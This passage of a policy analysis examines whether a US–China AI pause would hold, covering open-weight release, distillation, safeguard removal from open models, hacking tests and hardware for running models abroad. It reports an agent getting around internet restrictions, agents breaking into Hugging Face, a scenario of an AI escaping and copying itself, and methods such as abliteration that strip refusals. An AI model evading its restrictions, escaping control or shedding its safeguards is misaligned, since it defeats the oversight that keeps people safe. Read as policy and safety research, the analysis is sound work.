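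Almost every input to these dates is an assumption. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control, which determine the payoffs. Gan also assumes the catastrophe probabilities, the cost of monitoring, the growth of compute and its effect on research. The follower is given a fixed twelve months to respond to a secret advance by the leader. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, the deal may hold only through month 12.4. The 18.9 figure is best read as an illustration of how these assumptions combine.

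"Holds" is also a modest standard, meaning only that a calculating government wouldn't find cheating worthwhile. At the minimum level of monitoring, a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, and on the first day of the pause the average wait for a finding would be about 31 months. Governments that fear a rival's breakout might want far better odds.

Whatever the payoffs, the time to respond shrinks if chips accumulate while capability stands still. But Gan's model takes the growth of compute as given. An agreement that also limited the supply of new chips would slow this decline, and one that froze the stock of chips would stop it.

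A follower can catch a frozen leader and still lose the race. In Gan's calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day while the leader waits out all 36 months passes the leader's frozen level. But the leader reaches the top of the scale first, at month 39.6, because the follower has nobody to copy once it is ahead. This is reassuring for two governments that fear losing the race, but much less so for people worried about misuse, which doesn't depend on who wins.

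### Adding open release

Gan's model doesn't include open weights. The extension in this part is not Gan's, and it needs only one more quantity, the delay d between the day the follower finishes a model and the day it publishes the weights. If only the leader stops, public weights reach the frozen level after

12 + d months

If the follower waits one month to release its model publicly, anyone can download a model as good as the halted leader's in month 13. If it waits six months, this happens in month 18. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, the times fall to 5.4 and 10.4 months.

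Dangerous abilities may become public before the follower fully catches up, because it keeps publishing models along the way. In the simpler version of Gan's model, the follower closes half the gap in about four months. An ability halfway between the two countries' models would then be public after about five months with the short delay and ten with the long one.

The sum may also count some of the delay twice. The lags measured in 2026 are for published models, so they already include the time a Chinese company waits before publishing. To the extent that the six-month lag is based on these measurements, public weights would reach the frozen level closer to month 12 than to month 12 + d.

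On the other hand, d might become very long, because a company that publishes weights while it is behind may prefer to sell access once it catches up. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, says that Chinese laboratories already seem to be moving away from open releases and keeping their best models proprietary. Epoch AI also reports signs of this at Alibaba, but it lists other companies that moved toward open releases, such as Baidu after DeepSeek released R1.

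If the follower also stops, it may still publish what it has already built, so after d months the public has a model as good as the leader's was six months before the pause. The follower releases nothing better after that, whether d is one month or six. The public gets no model as good as the halted leader's as long as both countries comply and nobody outside the agreement builds one.

A follower that cheats would have to stop publishing its weights, because posting them would reveal that it had broken the agreement. If it restarted secretly in month 12, it would reach the frozen level 8.6 months later, in month 20.6. The public would get the weights only through a leak or theft, or if the country no longer cared about being caught.

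Open weights also weaken one of Gan's more encouraging results. In the paper's simulations, a twelve-month pause by the leader alone, with the freed compute going to safety research, lowers the worldwide probability of an AI catastrophe from 80% to 29%. The 80% rests on assumption, so the size of the drop matters more than the level. In this calculation, the danger ends when the first country reaches the top of the scale, for example because it then intervenes against the other. If the follower also goes on to reach the top, the same pause lowers the probability only from 99% to 94%. These pessimistic figures fit open weights better, because once thousands of people hold copies of a model, there is no single program to intervene against.

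### How much Chinese progress rests on distillation

To distil a closed model, a developer collects its answers to many questions, ideally with the reasoning behind them, and trains its own model to predict that text. This can work very well on a small scale. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports an experiment in which a small open model from Meta initially solved 0.76% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Training on questions and answers alone raised this to 3.4%, while training on reasoning from leading American models raised it to between 52% and 55%. On a harder set, the reasoning brought it only to 12–16%, compared with 11% from questions and answers alone.

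Anthropic makes the strongest case that distillation matters at the frontier. It argues in a policy paper that Chinese laboratories have stayed close through talent, distillation and evasion of chip controls, and that the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping the last two. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and would gain from the restrictions it recommends.

In early 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to run more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open Olmo models, wrote that he thought DeepSeek's share would have a negligible effect. He estimated that the other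 two might have gathered 150 to 400 billion tokens (word fragments) of text, enough to improve a model noticeably. The comparable dataset for Olmo 3 had 20 billion. Even so, he did not consider distillation a crucial factor in these companies' abilities.

His main reason is that most of the later gains in training the best models now come from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and learns from its own successes and failures. Another model's attempts are a poor substitute. Copied answers are useful earlier, to give a model a first grasp of how to reason about a new kind of problem. Lambert adds in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the best available model is often not the best teacher. He also thinks that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came too late to have taught Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 anything.

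*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, goes further and predicts that losing access to American models would not greatly hamper Chinese laboratories. DeepSeek had already used reinforcement learning alone to train one version of R1 to reason. Chinese companies could also pay Chinese experts to write out solutions, as American companies do now. The paper argues that Chinese companies distil mainly because it is cheaper. The author has an interest too, since Zyphra also trains on other models' outputs.

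Epoch AI takes a position between these. From evidence it calls patchy, it guesses that distillation makes a tenfold compute disadvantage several times smaller but doesn't remove it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution reached a similar view in testimony to the House of Representatives. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), he calls the distillation campaigns serious but says they don't fully explain Chinese progress, pointing to the original research that Chinese laboratories publish.

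The evidence favours the sceptics on reinforcement learning, which a company has to do for itself. But even if distillation is minor, Gan's diffusion term might not be, because it also covers algorithms that the follower copies from the leader's publications, former employees or stolen files. Epoch AI gives the example of OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, which several other laboratories matched within months. This copying would also end during a pause, once followers had absorbed what the leader knew when it stopped. Smuggled chips and rented foreign datacentres, the other half of Anthropic's complaint, would keep contributing to the follower's own research.

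A follower could keep distilling the leader's frozen model after the halt, since the model would presumably remain on sale. The simplest pause that the AI Futures Project proposes would make companies spend all their compute on serving customers, which might let distillers collect even more of the model's output.

Somewhat counterintuitively, a pause is safer if Chinese laboratories depend heavily on American models, because they should then slow down when the leader stops. If distillation is overrated, they should catch up sooner. Gan's calculations show the size of this effect for followers that are all six months behind but rely on the leader to different degrees. The two columns on public weights add the publication delay from the extension above.

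| Share of follower's progress from diffusion | Catch-up time (months) | Public weights, 1-month delay | Public weights, 6-month delay | Joint pause holds through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 | 13.0 | 18.0 | month 18.9 |
| 61% | 9.1 | 10.1 | 15.1 | month 8.0 |
| 41% | 7.6 | 8.6 | 13.6 | month 2.5 |
| None | 6.0 | 7.0 | 12.0 | never |
| None, equal compute | 4.4 | 5.4 | 10.4 | never |

Cutting off diffusion as a policy has the opposite effect, because the follower loses help and gains nothing in its place. If the United States halved the rate of diffusion and the follower's own research stayed the same, the catch-up time would rise from 12 months to 14.9 months. In a related argument for slowing American companies, the AI Futures Project says that China would then have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

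### The company pauses of August and September 2026

A steady lag can't settle this dispute. Followers would show one if they relied on the leader's discoveries, but Epoch AI offers another explanation, that the compute gap has also stayed roughly constant. Watching whether followers kept advancing after the leader halted would help distinguish the two explanations. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped part of their work in the late summer of 2026, but those weeks may not be a reliable test.

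On 18 August OpenAI announced it had paused some of the reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped using some riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In late September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause training and most other work on its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported.

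Chinese companies kept releasing models. DeepSeek put out an experimental version of V4 Flash on 21 August, according to Bloomberg. In September Xiaomi published the weights of MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which Xiaomi says scored 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis index, slightly above Kimi K3 at 44. But such models take months to build, so most of the work on both must have come before the pauses. The American frontier also advanced. OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

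The pauses were also too short to have a measurable effect. In the simpler version of Gan's model, a complete halt of two weeks lets the follower close about 8% of the gap. If Epoch AI's index tracks capability in the same way, its 8-point gap would shrink by about two-thirds of a point, which is well within the margin of error.

Learning how much followers depend on the leader would take a much longer halt. After three months, a follower that had drawn four-fifths of its speed from the leader would have closed 41% of the gap, and one that had drawn none would have closed 50%, a difference of less than one point on the index. After six months, the figures would be 69% and 100%, a difference of about two and a half index points, which might just be large enough to detect.

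## What can be done with weights once they are released

A catch-up time gives the month when public weights reach the level of a halted leader, but people keep working on a model after its developer publishes it. They can remove its refusals, train it further, connect it to better software and run it for longer. This work can continue during a slowdown because it doesn't require a new model from a leading company.

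### What the developer gives up

News emerged in September 2026 that people had used Claude in ways that could help develop biological weapons. Anthropic banned and reported the accounts, and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* attributes the discovery partly to Claude running on a closed system that Anthropic oversees. If the same people had run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer would not have seen what they were doing and would have had no accounts to ban.

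The developer also loses the power to refuse particular uses. Companies that serve closed models often use filters to block dangerous questions and answers. A developer can publish the same filters with an open model, but users can easily switch them off (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). Licence terms are hard to enforce too. Meta's models, for example, were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes that the licence prohibited (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*).

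A developer also needs control of the copies to patch or recall a model. In April 2025, outside testers found that an updated version of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it published that August. According to Casper and colleagues, people were downloading it more than 3 million times a month.

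Defenders sometimes benefit from this lack of control. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the largest public repository of open models. Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on closed models, including Claude Opus, had blocked its work as a suspected attack. In a letter that month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use.

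### Copies already out and copies still to come

An agreement can stop developers from publishing new models, but it can't withdraw the copies people have already downloaded, because nobody knows where all of them are. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already in wide use across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track.

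The committee compares released weights to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012. Removing the equipment later took years and billions of dollars. Weights would be harder to remove because anyone can copy them to a private disk, while network equipment stays where the carrier installed it.

Governments could still make released weights harder to get. If the large repositories took a model down, casual users would have more trouble finding it, but existing copies would keep working and people could pass them on.

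Released weights remain available permanently, so a slowdown would not remove the models developers had already published. The hacking tests of 2026 show how much a few months can matter. The first two rows of the table use results from UK AISI and CAISI, who ran both models through AISI's 32-step simulated attack. The third row uses Moonshot's own test, as reported by Colville in *Closing in on Mythos 5*, so its scores are not comparable with the others.

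| If all releases had stopped on | Strongest public weights for hacking | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Step 11 of 32 on average |
| 1 September 2026 | Kimi K3 | Step 17 on average, and all 32 steps in one attempt out of ten |
| 1 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 81 on Moonshot's test, compared with 33 for its predecessor |

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, an agreement could still have prevented their release.

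Stopping the flow delays some people much more than others. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models how long different groups take to get a comparable model by another route, such as theft, distillation or a foreign release. In the main example, this takes well-resourced attackers 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders 1.43 years. If a group finds substitutes at a constant rate λ per year, the share of a model's usefulness that immediate release would still add after t years is

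added share = e^(−λt)

After one year, releasing a model adds 39% of its usefulness for the most capable attackers (λ = 0.95) and 50% for defenders (λ = 0.70). It adds nearly 100% for opportunistic misusers, who have almost no other way to get it. Withholding a model therefore holds back opportunistic misusers most, and it delays defenders more than it delays the most capable attackers.

Commey assumes these rates, and a slowdown would change them. Both groups find substitutes partly through competitors' releases. If every leading developer stopped publishing weights, both groups would wait longer for a substitute. If only one country's developers stopped, developers elsewhere could still supply substitutes, and the attackers would lose little.

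### How long safeguards last

Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit, tested 134 models with 627 requests that a terrorist planning an attack might make. According to The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026), 81 models gave a complete answer, 51 gave useful advice, and two provisionally passed. Open and closed models scored about the same, so developers of open models may have trained them as carefully as developers of closed models did.

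The nonprofit also tested 13 models with their safeguards removed, and all 13 failed. The usual removal method, called abliteration, cancels the patterns in the weights that lead a model to refuse. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that the score of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model from 2024, fell from 97 out of 100 to about 3 on the group's safety test. Removing the safeguards with tools available online is free and takes minutes for small models and up to three days for leading ones.

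Few people need to remove a model's safeguards themselves. In late September 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 repositories of models advertised as uncensored or free of safeguards. Commey argues that removable safeguards are still useful because they deter opportunistic misuse. They probably do in the first days after a release, but the deterrent weakens once anyone can download a stripped copy.

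The test measures only whether a model provides what someone asks for, not whether that person could carry out an attack. Tech Against Terrorism identified one extremist chatbot but found no other evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models.

Researchers have tried to train models to resist this kind of tampering. They can't make it impossible, so they aim to make harmful fine-tuning too laborious to be worthwhile. Researchers who propose a method often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. But Casper and colleagues find that when other teams attack these defences, the best last for only several hundred training steps, or updates of the weights. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

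Even if a safeguard withstands thousands of training steps, an attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to get past it. Collecting suitable training data could be a bigger obstacle, although nobody knows how big. Results from different studies are hard to compare because each team chooses its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to fix this by testing 21 open-weight models against the same nine attacks.

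Filtering the training data looks more promising, because removing a model's refusals can't expose dangerous knowledge it never learned. The main demonstration is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which Casper and O'Brien both worked on. *Deep Ignorance* reports that filtering took less than 1% of the training compute and left the model knowing much less about biological threats, an effect that withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning. However, the filter also removed many harmless documents, and the model could still answer questions about biological threats when a user supplied a relevant textbook or paper.

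Others have had less success. For gpt-oss, OpenAI cut the data from several biology datasets by about half, and the model's biology scores were still in line with its general ability. Halving the data is much milder than removing a subject, so this is weak evidence against strict filtering. UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) is more worrying. It found that filtering worked on open protein models without much harm to their other abilities, but that fine-tuning could sometimes undo it.

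Hacking is probably harder to filter out of training data than biology, because it draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming. Moonshot says that removing dangerous hacking data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro lowered the model's hacking score by 9.5 percentage points. The score still rose from 33 to 81, which Moonshot attributed to better general coding data. Artificial Analysis, an outside tester, ranked the model first among open-weight models for hacking and found that it refused no questions on safety grounds.

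### How much ability people can add

Removing a model's refusals exposes abilities it already has. Adding new abilities is harder, and OpenAI has run the most thorough test of this. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could before releasing it. They assumed an adversary with strong technical skills and a seven-figure dollar budget for compute, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

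The team used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning methods. They first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests. This brought refusals close to zero and left the model's general scores intact. They then trained one version on biology tasks with a web browser and another on 264 hacking puzzles.

| What the team tried | Effect in biology | Effect in hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals | One of the two main sources of improvement | None, since the model had never refused |
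| Giving it a web browser | The other main source | Useful information in only 4% of cases |
| Training on specialist tasks | Still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols | A slight gain on professional puzzles, within the margin of error |
| Making many attempts | No gain from choosing the most common answer | An estimated 367 attempts to solve 75% of professional puzzles |

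The team compared the results with those of o3, OpenAI's leading closed reasoning model from earlier that year. In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On tests by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with browsing. In hacking, every version did worse than o3, and none could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints.

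OpenAI rates a model's capability in biology as "High" if it could meaningfully help novices create known threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's advisory group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" in biology or hacking. OpenAI then published the weights.

The study is limited because OpenAI was judging its own product, the training sets were small, and the tools were simple. The model had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, so another developer's less polished model might have more room to improve. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could gradually bring open models to a dangerous level even if no single release looked like a big step. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

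The model did poorly at hacking because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up too soon on promising approaches. Training on hacking puzzles did little to correct these general weaknesses, but better models have fewer of them. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step attack once in ten attempts without any special fine-tuning. The comparison is rough because the simulated networks were different, but it suggests that a newer base model helps an attacker far more than expensive fine-tuning of an old one.

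Government institutes have tested the leading Chinese models with their trained-in safeguards intact. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved developing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). The model also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models CAISI tested. CAISI calls these results a lower bound on misuse because it used only prompts and tested no copy without safeguards.

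Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive tasks either, so its failures in the joint test reflect the limits of its ability. It scored 32% on a set of 41 flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But it never ran code of its choice on the target, which the leading closed models did for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Removing refusals would add little here, just as it did not improve gpt-oss's hacking.

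Repeated attempts might make an attack more likely to succeed. If Kimi K3's true chance of completing the simulated attack is one in ten, an attacker who can try 22 times has a 90% chance of at least one success. That rate is poorly established because it rests on one success in ten attempts. AISI's network also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas repeated failures on a real network could expose the attacker. Wallace and colleagues note that hundreds of attempts are more practical for work done in private, such as searching open-source code for flaws.

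Better tools also help without any change to the weights. A Security, an Israeli company, ran seven models inside its own system of four cooperating agents, which looked for flaws planted in web applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports these results from November 2026:

| Model | Weights | Share of flaws found per run | Cost per confirmed flaw |
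|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | 93% | $0.81 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 86% | $10.49 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 86% | $9.54 |

The other closed models found fewer flaws, and the most expensive, GPT-5.6 Sol, cost $31.85 per flaw. These prices cover only the four agents, so a full scan would cost more. The results show that an open model can match closed ones on a narrow task with good software built around it, and developers can keep improving that software after the weights stop changing. A Security didn't test the models without its system, so the results don't show how much the tools added.

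### Whether a frozen frontier also freezes the stock

If new open-weight releases stopped along with frontier development, holders of public weights would lose their most important source of progress, better base models. Someone would still remove the safeguards from the best public model within days. People could then get more from it, within the limits of their hardware, by building better agents, making more attempts and giving it newly published research to read.

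These gains probably have a ceiling, since OpenAI's team got little from fine-tuning a model that was already well trained. Copying a halted leader might also add little. The same team trained gpt-oss on successful hacking solutions from a precursor of o3 without improving its scores, which fits Lambert's doubts about distillation. But a pause of several years would give thousands of people far more time than one team had. A group with enough compute could also train public weights so much further that it was in effect building a new model, and an agreement would need to limit that as training.

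The timeline in *AI 2027* leaves only a small margin for such gains. Suppose all releases stop on the day of the October 2027 vote. With a four-month lag, the best public weights are as good as the leading closed model of June 2027, one month short of Agent-3-mini, the model the government fears in terrorists' hands. With a seven-month lag, they are four months short. OpenAI's results don't convert into months, so we can't use them to determine whether fine-tuning and better tools would close either gap. Research is also moving so fast by then that a single month brings a lot of progress.

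A freeze would still help defenders by giving them more time to fix software flaws before open-weight models gain abilities beyond the reach of those already released. Defenders have no such time left for abilities the released models already have, and protecting people against a pathogen takes much longer than updating software.

A government planning a slowdown should therefore judge public models by what they can do with refusals removed and the best available tools, and allow for some further improvement. It also has a reason to stop the release of dangerous weights before it stops development, because it can't withdraw weights once they are released.

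## Who can run near-frontier models outside the United States and China

Anyone with enough disk space can download the weights of Kimi K3, but few people own hardware that can run them. During a slowdown, the cost of that hardware would determine who could keep using the released models. Hardware for the largest models of 2026 costs roughly what a university or a medium-sized company could pay, so almost any government could afford it too.

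### What one copy needs

A model runs at a useful speed only if the chips hold all its weights in their own fast memory. The space this takes is easy to calculate:

memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model's parameters are the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, a trillion parameters take up 1,000 GB. An H100 chip has 80 GB of memory, so holding the weights requires 13 chips. Engineers can store the numbers less precisely, usually with little loss of quality. At half a byte each, the same model takes up 500 GB and fits on 7 chips.

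The chips also need working memory, because the model stores intermediate results for every token it is handling. The memory needed therefore grows with the length of each task and the number of users served at once.

| Model | Parameters | Size of the weights | 80 GB chips for the weights alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example, one byte each | 1 trillion | 1,000 GB | 13 |
| Example, half a byte each | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 7 |
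| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | about 960 GB | 12 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,560 GB | 20 |

DeepSeek's V4-Pro fits on a single server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a guide to running the model with the free software vLLM. The chips have 1,128 GB of memory in total (141 GB each), which leaves about 170 GB of working memory once the model is loaded. vLLM's settings allow requests of up to 800,000 tokens. The H200 setup in NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* allows only about 86,000, and Nvidia uses eight newer B200 chips for the model's full million. With requests that long, the August version of the model takes minutes to produce the first word of its answer, according to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*.

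Kimi K3 needs more than one such server. Eight chips with 192 GB each hold 1,536 GB, slightly less than the weights alone. Yotta Labs (2026), a cloud vendor, puts the minimum at about 2 TB, the memory of 25 H100s. It also reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for serving customers. Twenty-five H100s cost between $625,000 and $1 million at a typical price of $25,000 to $40,000 each, before servers and networking. Someone who needs the model for only a few days can rent the chips instead.

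V4-Pro and Kimi K3 need a lot of memory but do little calculation for their size. Both are "mixtures of experts", which use only a small part of their parameters for each token. V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion, and Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion. Once the parameters are in memory, one installation can therefore serve many people at the same time.

### Dangers that need few chips and dangers that need many

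In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain runs 400,000 copies of Safer-3 in February 2028. Each thinks at 75 times human speed, so together they do as much thinking as 30 million people working without a break. If each copy of a trillion-parameter model needed its own 13 chips, they would need 5.2 million chips in total. OpenBrain would need far fewer because many copies can share one set of weights, though every copy still needs working memory and computation. The research also needs chips for experiments, which Kokotajlo and colleagues regard as the main limit on its speed.

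A person who wants help making a pathogen needs to run only one conversation at a time. The 25 chips that hold Kimi K3 are more than enough for that, and so is a rented server with a smaller model. Breaking into a company's network takes more attempts, but an attacker can make them one after another on the same machines. A model that escaped human control could also start with little hardware. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds in January 2027 that Agent-2 could hack into servers and install copies of itself if it escaped.

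Overtaking a paused leader takes a large number of AI chips, as does running an economy or an army with AI. Limits on large clusters can therefore slow a race, but they do little to stop an amateur with a pathogen or a hacker with a stolen password, because neither needs a large cluster.

### How widely people use Chinese open models

Nobody knows how many copies of the Chinese models are running abroad. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) points out that users can run open weights on any suitable hardware, so no central source has complete data. The available figures come from download counts, marketplaces and hosting companies.

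Models from Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads from Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, slightly more than the 15.8% for models from American developers. In September 2025, 63% of the new fine-tuned or otherwise modified models on the site were based on Chinese models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that people had published more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by early 2026.

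These download figures are a poor guide to the use of near-frontier models, because people mostly download small ones. Luong found that the most popular model on Hugging Face in late 2025 was a video captioner from ByteDance with about 7 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up about 7 GB and fits on a gaming computer. The figures also don't show whether the downloader used the model or how many copies they passed on.

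Marketplaces are more informative about large models, which most people rent by the token. One of the biggest is OpenRouter, where developers can choose among hundreds of models. In July 2026, its top five models by weekly tokens were Chinese open-weight models from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. Asplund reports in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that Chinese open models had grown from a small fraction of OpenRouter's traffic in March to more than half.

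OpenRouter handles only a small part of the world's AI use, though. It processed about 3 trillion tokens a day when Chinese models still made up a third of its traffic, according to *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, an article from the Shanghai university SUFE. In late 2025, Google was already processing about 14 trillion a day for developers and OpenAI 8.6 trillion. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models easily, so they probably care more about price than most AI users do. Its figures leave out people who run models on their own chips, whose access nobody can cut off.

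American companies use and host the Chinese models. Luong reports that Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service, and cites a venture capitalist's rough estimate that 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models, which sounds too high. Nvidia began offering the August version of V4-Pro to users worldwide eleven days after DeepSeek published it, according to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026). The cloud company Vultr offers customers a private installation of the April version, according to its *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*. A list of hosts shows where a model is available, but not how many people use it there.

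The US government could order American hosts to stop serving V4-Pro. But the model's licence lets anyone run and redistribute it, so a company in another country could take over those hosts' customers.

Government use is the hardest to count, because a ministry or army that runs a model in its own datacentre might appear in the public figures as a single download, or not at all.

### What other countries could do with their chips

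The world had AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s in May 2026, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* by Epoch AI's Josh You (2026). *Compute Forecast*, part of Europe 2031's scenario about Europe's future in AI, puts Europe's share at roughly 5%, or about a million H100-equivalents. One per cent of Europe's share would be enough for about 150 installations of the size Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3.

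Countries other than the United States and China may have about 12% of the world's AI computing power. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* maps 482 clusters from Epoch AI's data and finds 77.6% of their computing power in the United States and 10.8% in China, leaving 11.6% elsewhere. That is well below the roughly 20% implied by *AI 2027*. The map covers only clusters with a known location and speed, so the true share could be higher or lower.

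Europe 2031 forecasts that Europe's share will be slightly above 5% in 2031, and that the remaining countries' share will reach about 11% by the end of the decade. Companies and governments have announced very large datacentre projects in six of those countries. The last column of the table converts the projects' planned power into H100-equivalents at the 2026 average of about two-thirds of a million per gigawatt. Newer chips do more with the same power, so the datacentres, if built, would probably have more capacity than the table shows.

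| Country | Announced gigawatt-scale projects | Rough capacity in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 5 GW | 3.3 million |
| India | 5 GW | 3.3 million |
| South Korea | 4 GW | 2.7 million |
| Canada | 3.6 GW | 2.4 million |
| Saudi Arabia | 3.5 GW | 2.3 million |
| Brazil | 2.5 GW | 1.7 million |

The AI chips in a country may belong to foreign companies. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, and American cloud companies often build data centers abroad. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips but not where they are, leaves out chips smuggled into China, and puts a significant minority of the total under "Other". It therefore can't show how much compute France or India could control in a dispute with the United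 States.

Under a US–China slowdown, Brazil and Saudi Arabia could at least host the models already released. They could run these models for their own companies and ministries, and sell access to foreigners whose governments had banned such services. This takes very few chips, so they could do it without the planned datacentres.

Switzerland and Singapore could go further and fine-tune the models. Neither has a project on the gigawatt list, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) ranks them highest for AI researchers per head, and fine-tuning depends more on skill than on the number of chips. They could adapt a model to local languages, an industry or military work. The tests on gpt-oss suggest that fine-tuning alone would add little dangerous ability, but a government could spend far more than the seven-figure budget OpenAI assumed.

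France and South Korea might be able to use the released models to get closer to the frontier. South Korean developers produced nine of the notable language models of 2024–25, compared with 104 from the United States, 62 from China and six from Europe excluding Britain, according to *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG that uses Epoch AI's data. Large 3, from the French company Mistral, tied with models from DeepSeek and Alibaba in December 2025 on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. But it scored 40 on the Artificial Analysis index, far below the 66 for Moonshot's best model at the time. The United Arab Emirates has also published open models, and its planned datacentres are much larger than any that Mistral or the South Korean developers have used so far.

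None of these countries is close to the frontier now. The United States and China account for nearly all the compute that has gone into frontier models, according to a chart by the writer Poleg with data up to August 2026. But a third-country developer that started from published weights would begin only four to ten months behind a leader that had halted development, without having paid for the original training.

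### Whether the two powers can ignore everyone else

The treaty in *AI 2027* works without other countries because the two signatories hold most of the chips. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect that both sides would hide some clusters during a halt in the use of AI chips, but that a cluster with 5% of the earlier compute would do research only about 5% as fast. They consider this tolerable in the short run, but think that in the long run it would favour whichever side was better at smuggling and spying. A country outside the agreement would have the same advantage without needing to hide anything.

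How long the short run lasts depends on how research speed changes with compute. If Europe pooled all its AI chips in a single project, the project would have 5% of the world's compute, a tenth as much as OpenBrain has after merging with its rivals.

- If speed is proportional to compute, Europe would need about five years to repeat the leader's last six months of progress.
- If quadrupling compute only doubles the speed, as Gan assumes, Europe would work at about a third of the leader's speed and need about 19 months.
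- If Europe's compute also kept doubling every six months, it would need about 13 months, or about 11 if the leader's compute had been growing at the same rate before the halt.

China offers some evidence for the shorter times. It has about 11% of the world's AI compute measured by power, but its chips are less efficient, and Europe 2031 puts its share at only about 5% in H100-equivalents, which is roughly the same as Europe's. Chinese companies have still stayed within months of the frontier, though they also use smuggled chips and rented datacentres abroad. Europe's small share of compute is therefore no reason to dismiss it.

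A pooled European project is still unlikely. The chips are scattered and already in use for other work, many probably belong to American companies, and Europe has few teams that have trained a leading model. The US government could also slow the growth of one by refusing to sell it more chips. Almost all the computing power behind current models comes from a single chip foundry in Taiwan, according to Stanford HAI, and China couldn't replace that supply. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. But an embargo wouldn't affect chips that countries already have, so it would work much better before the gigawatt projects open than after.

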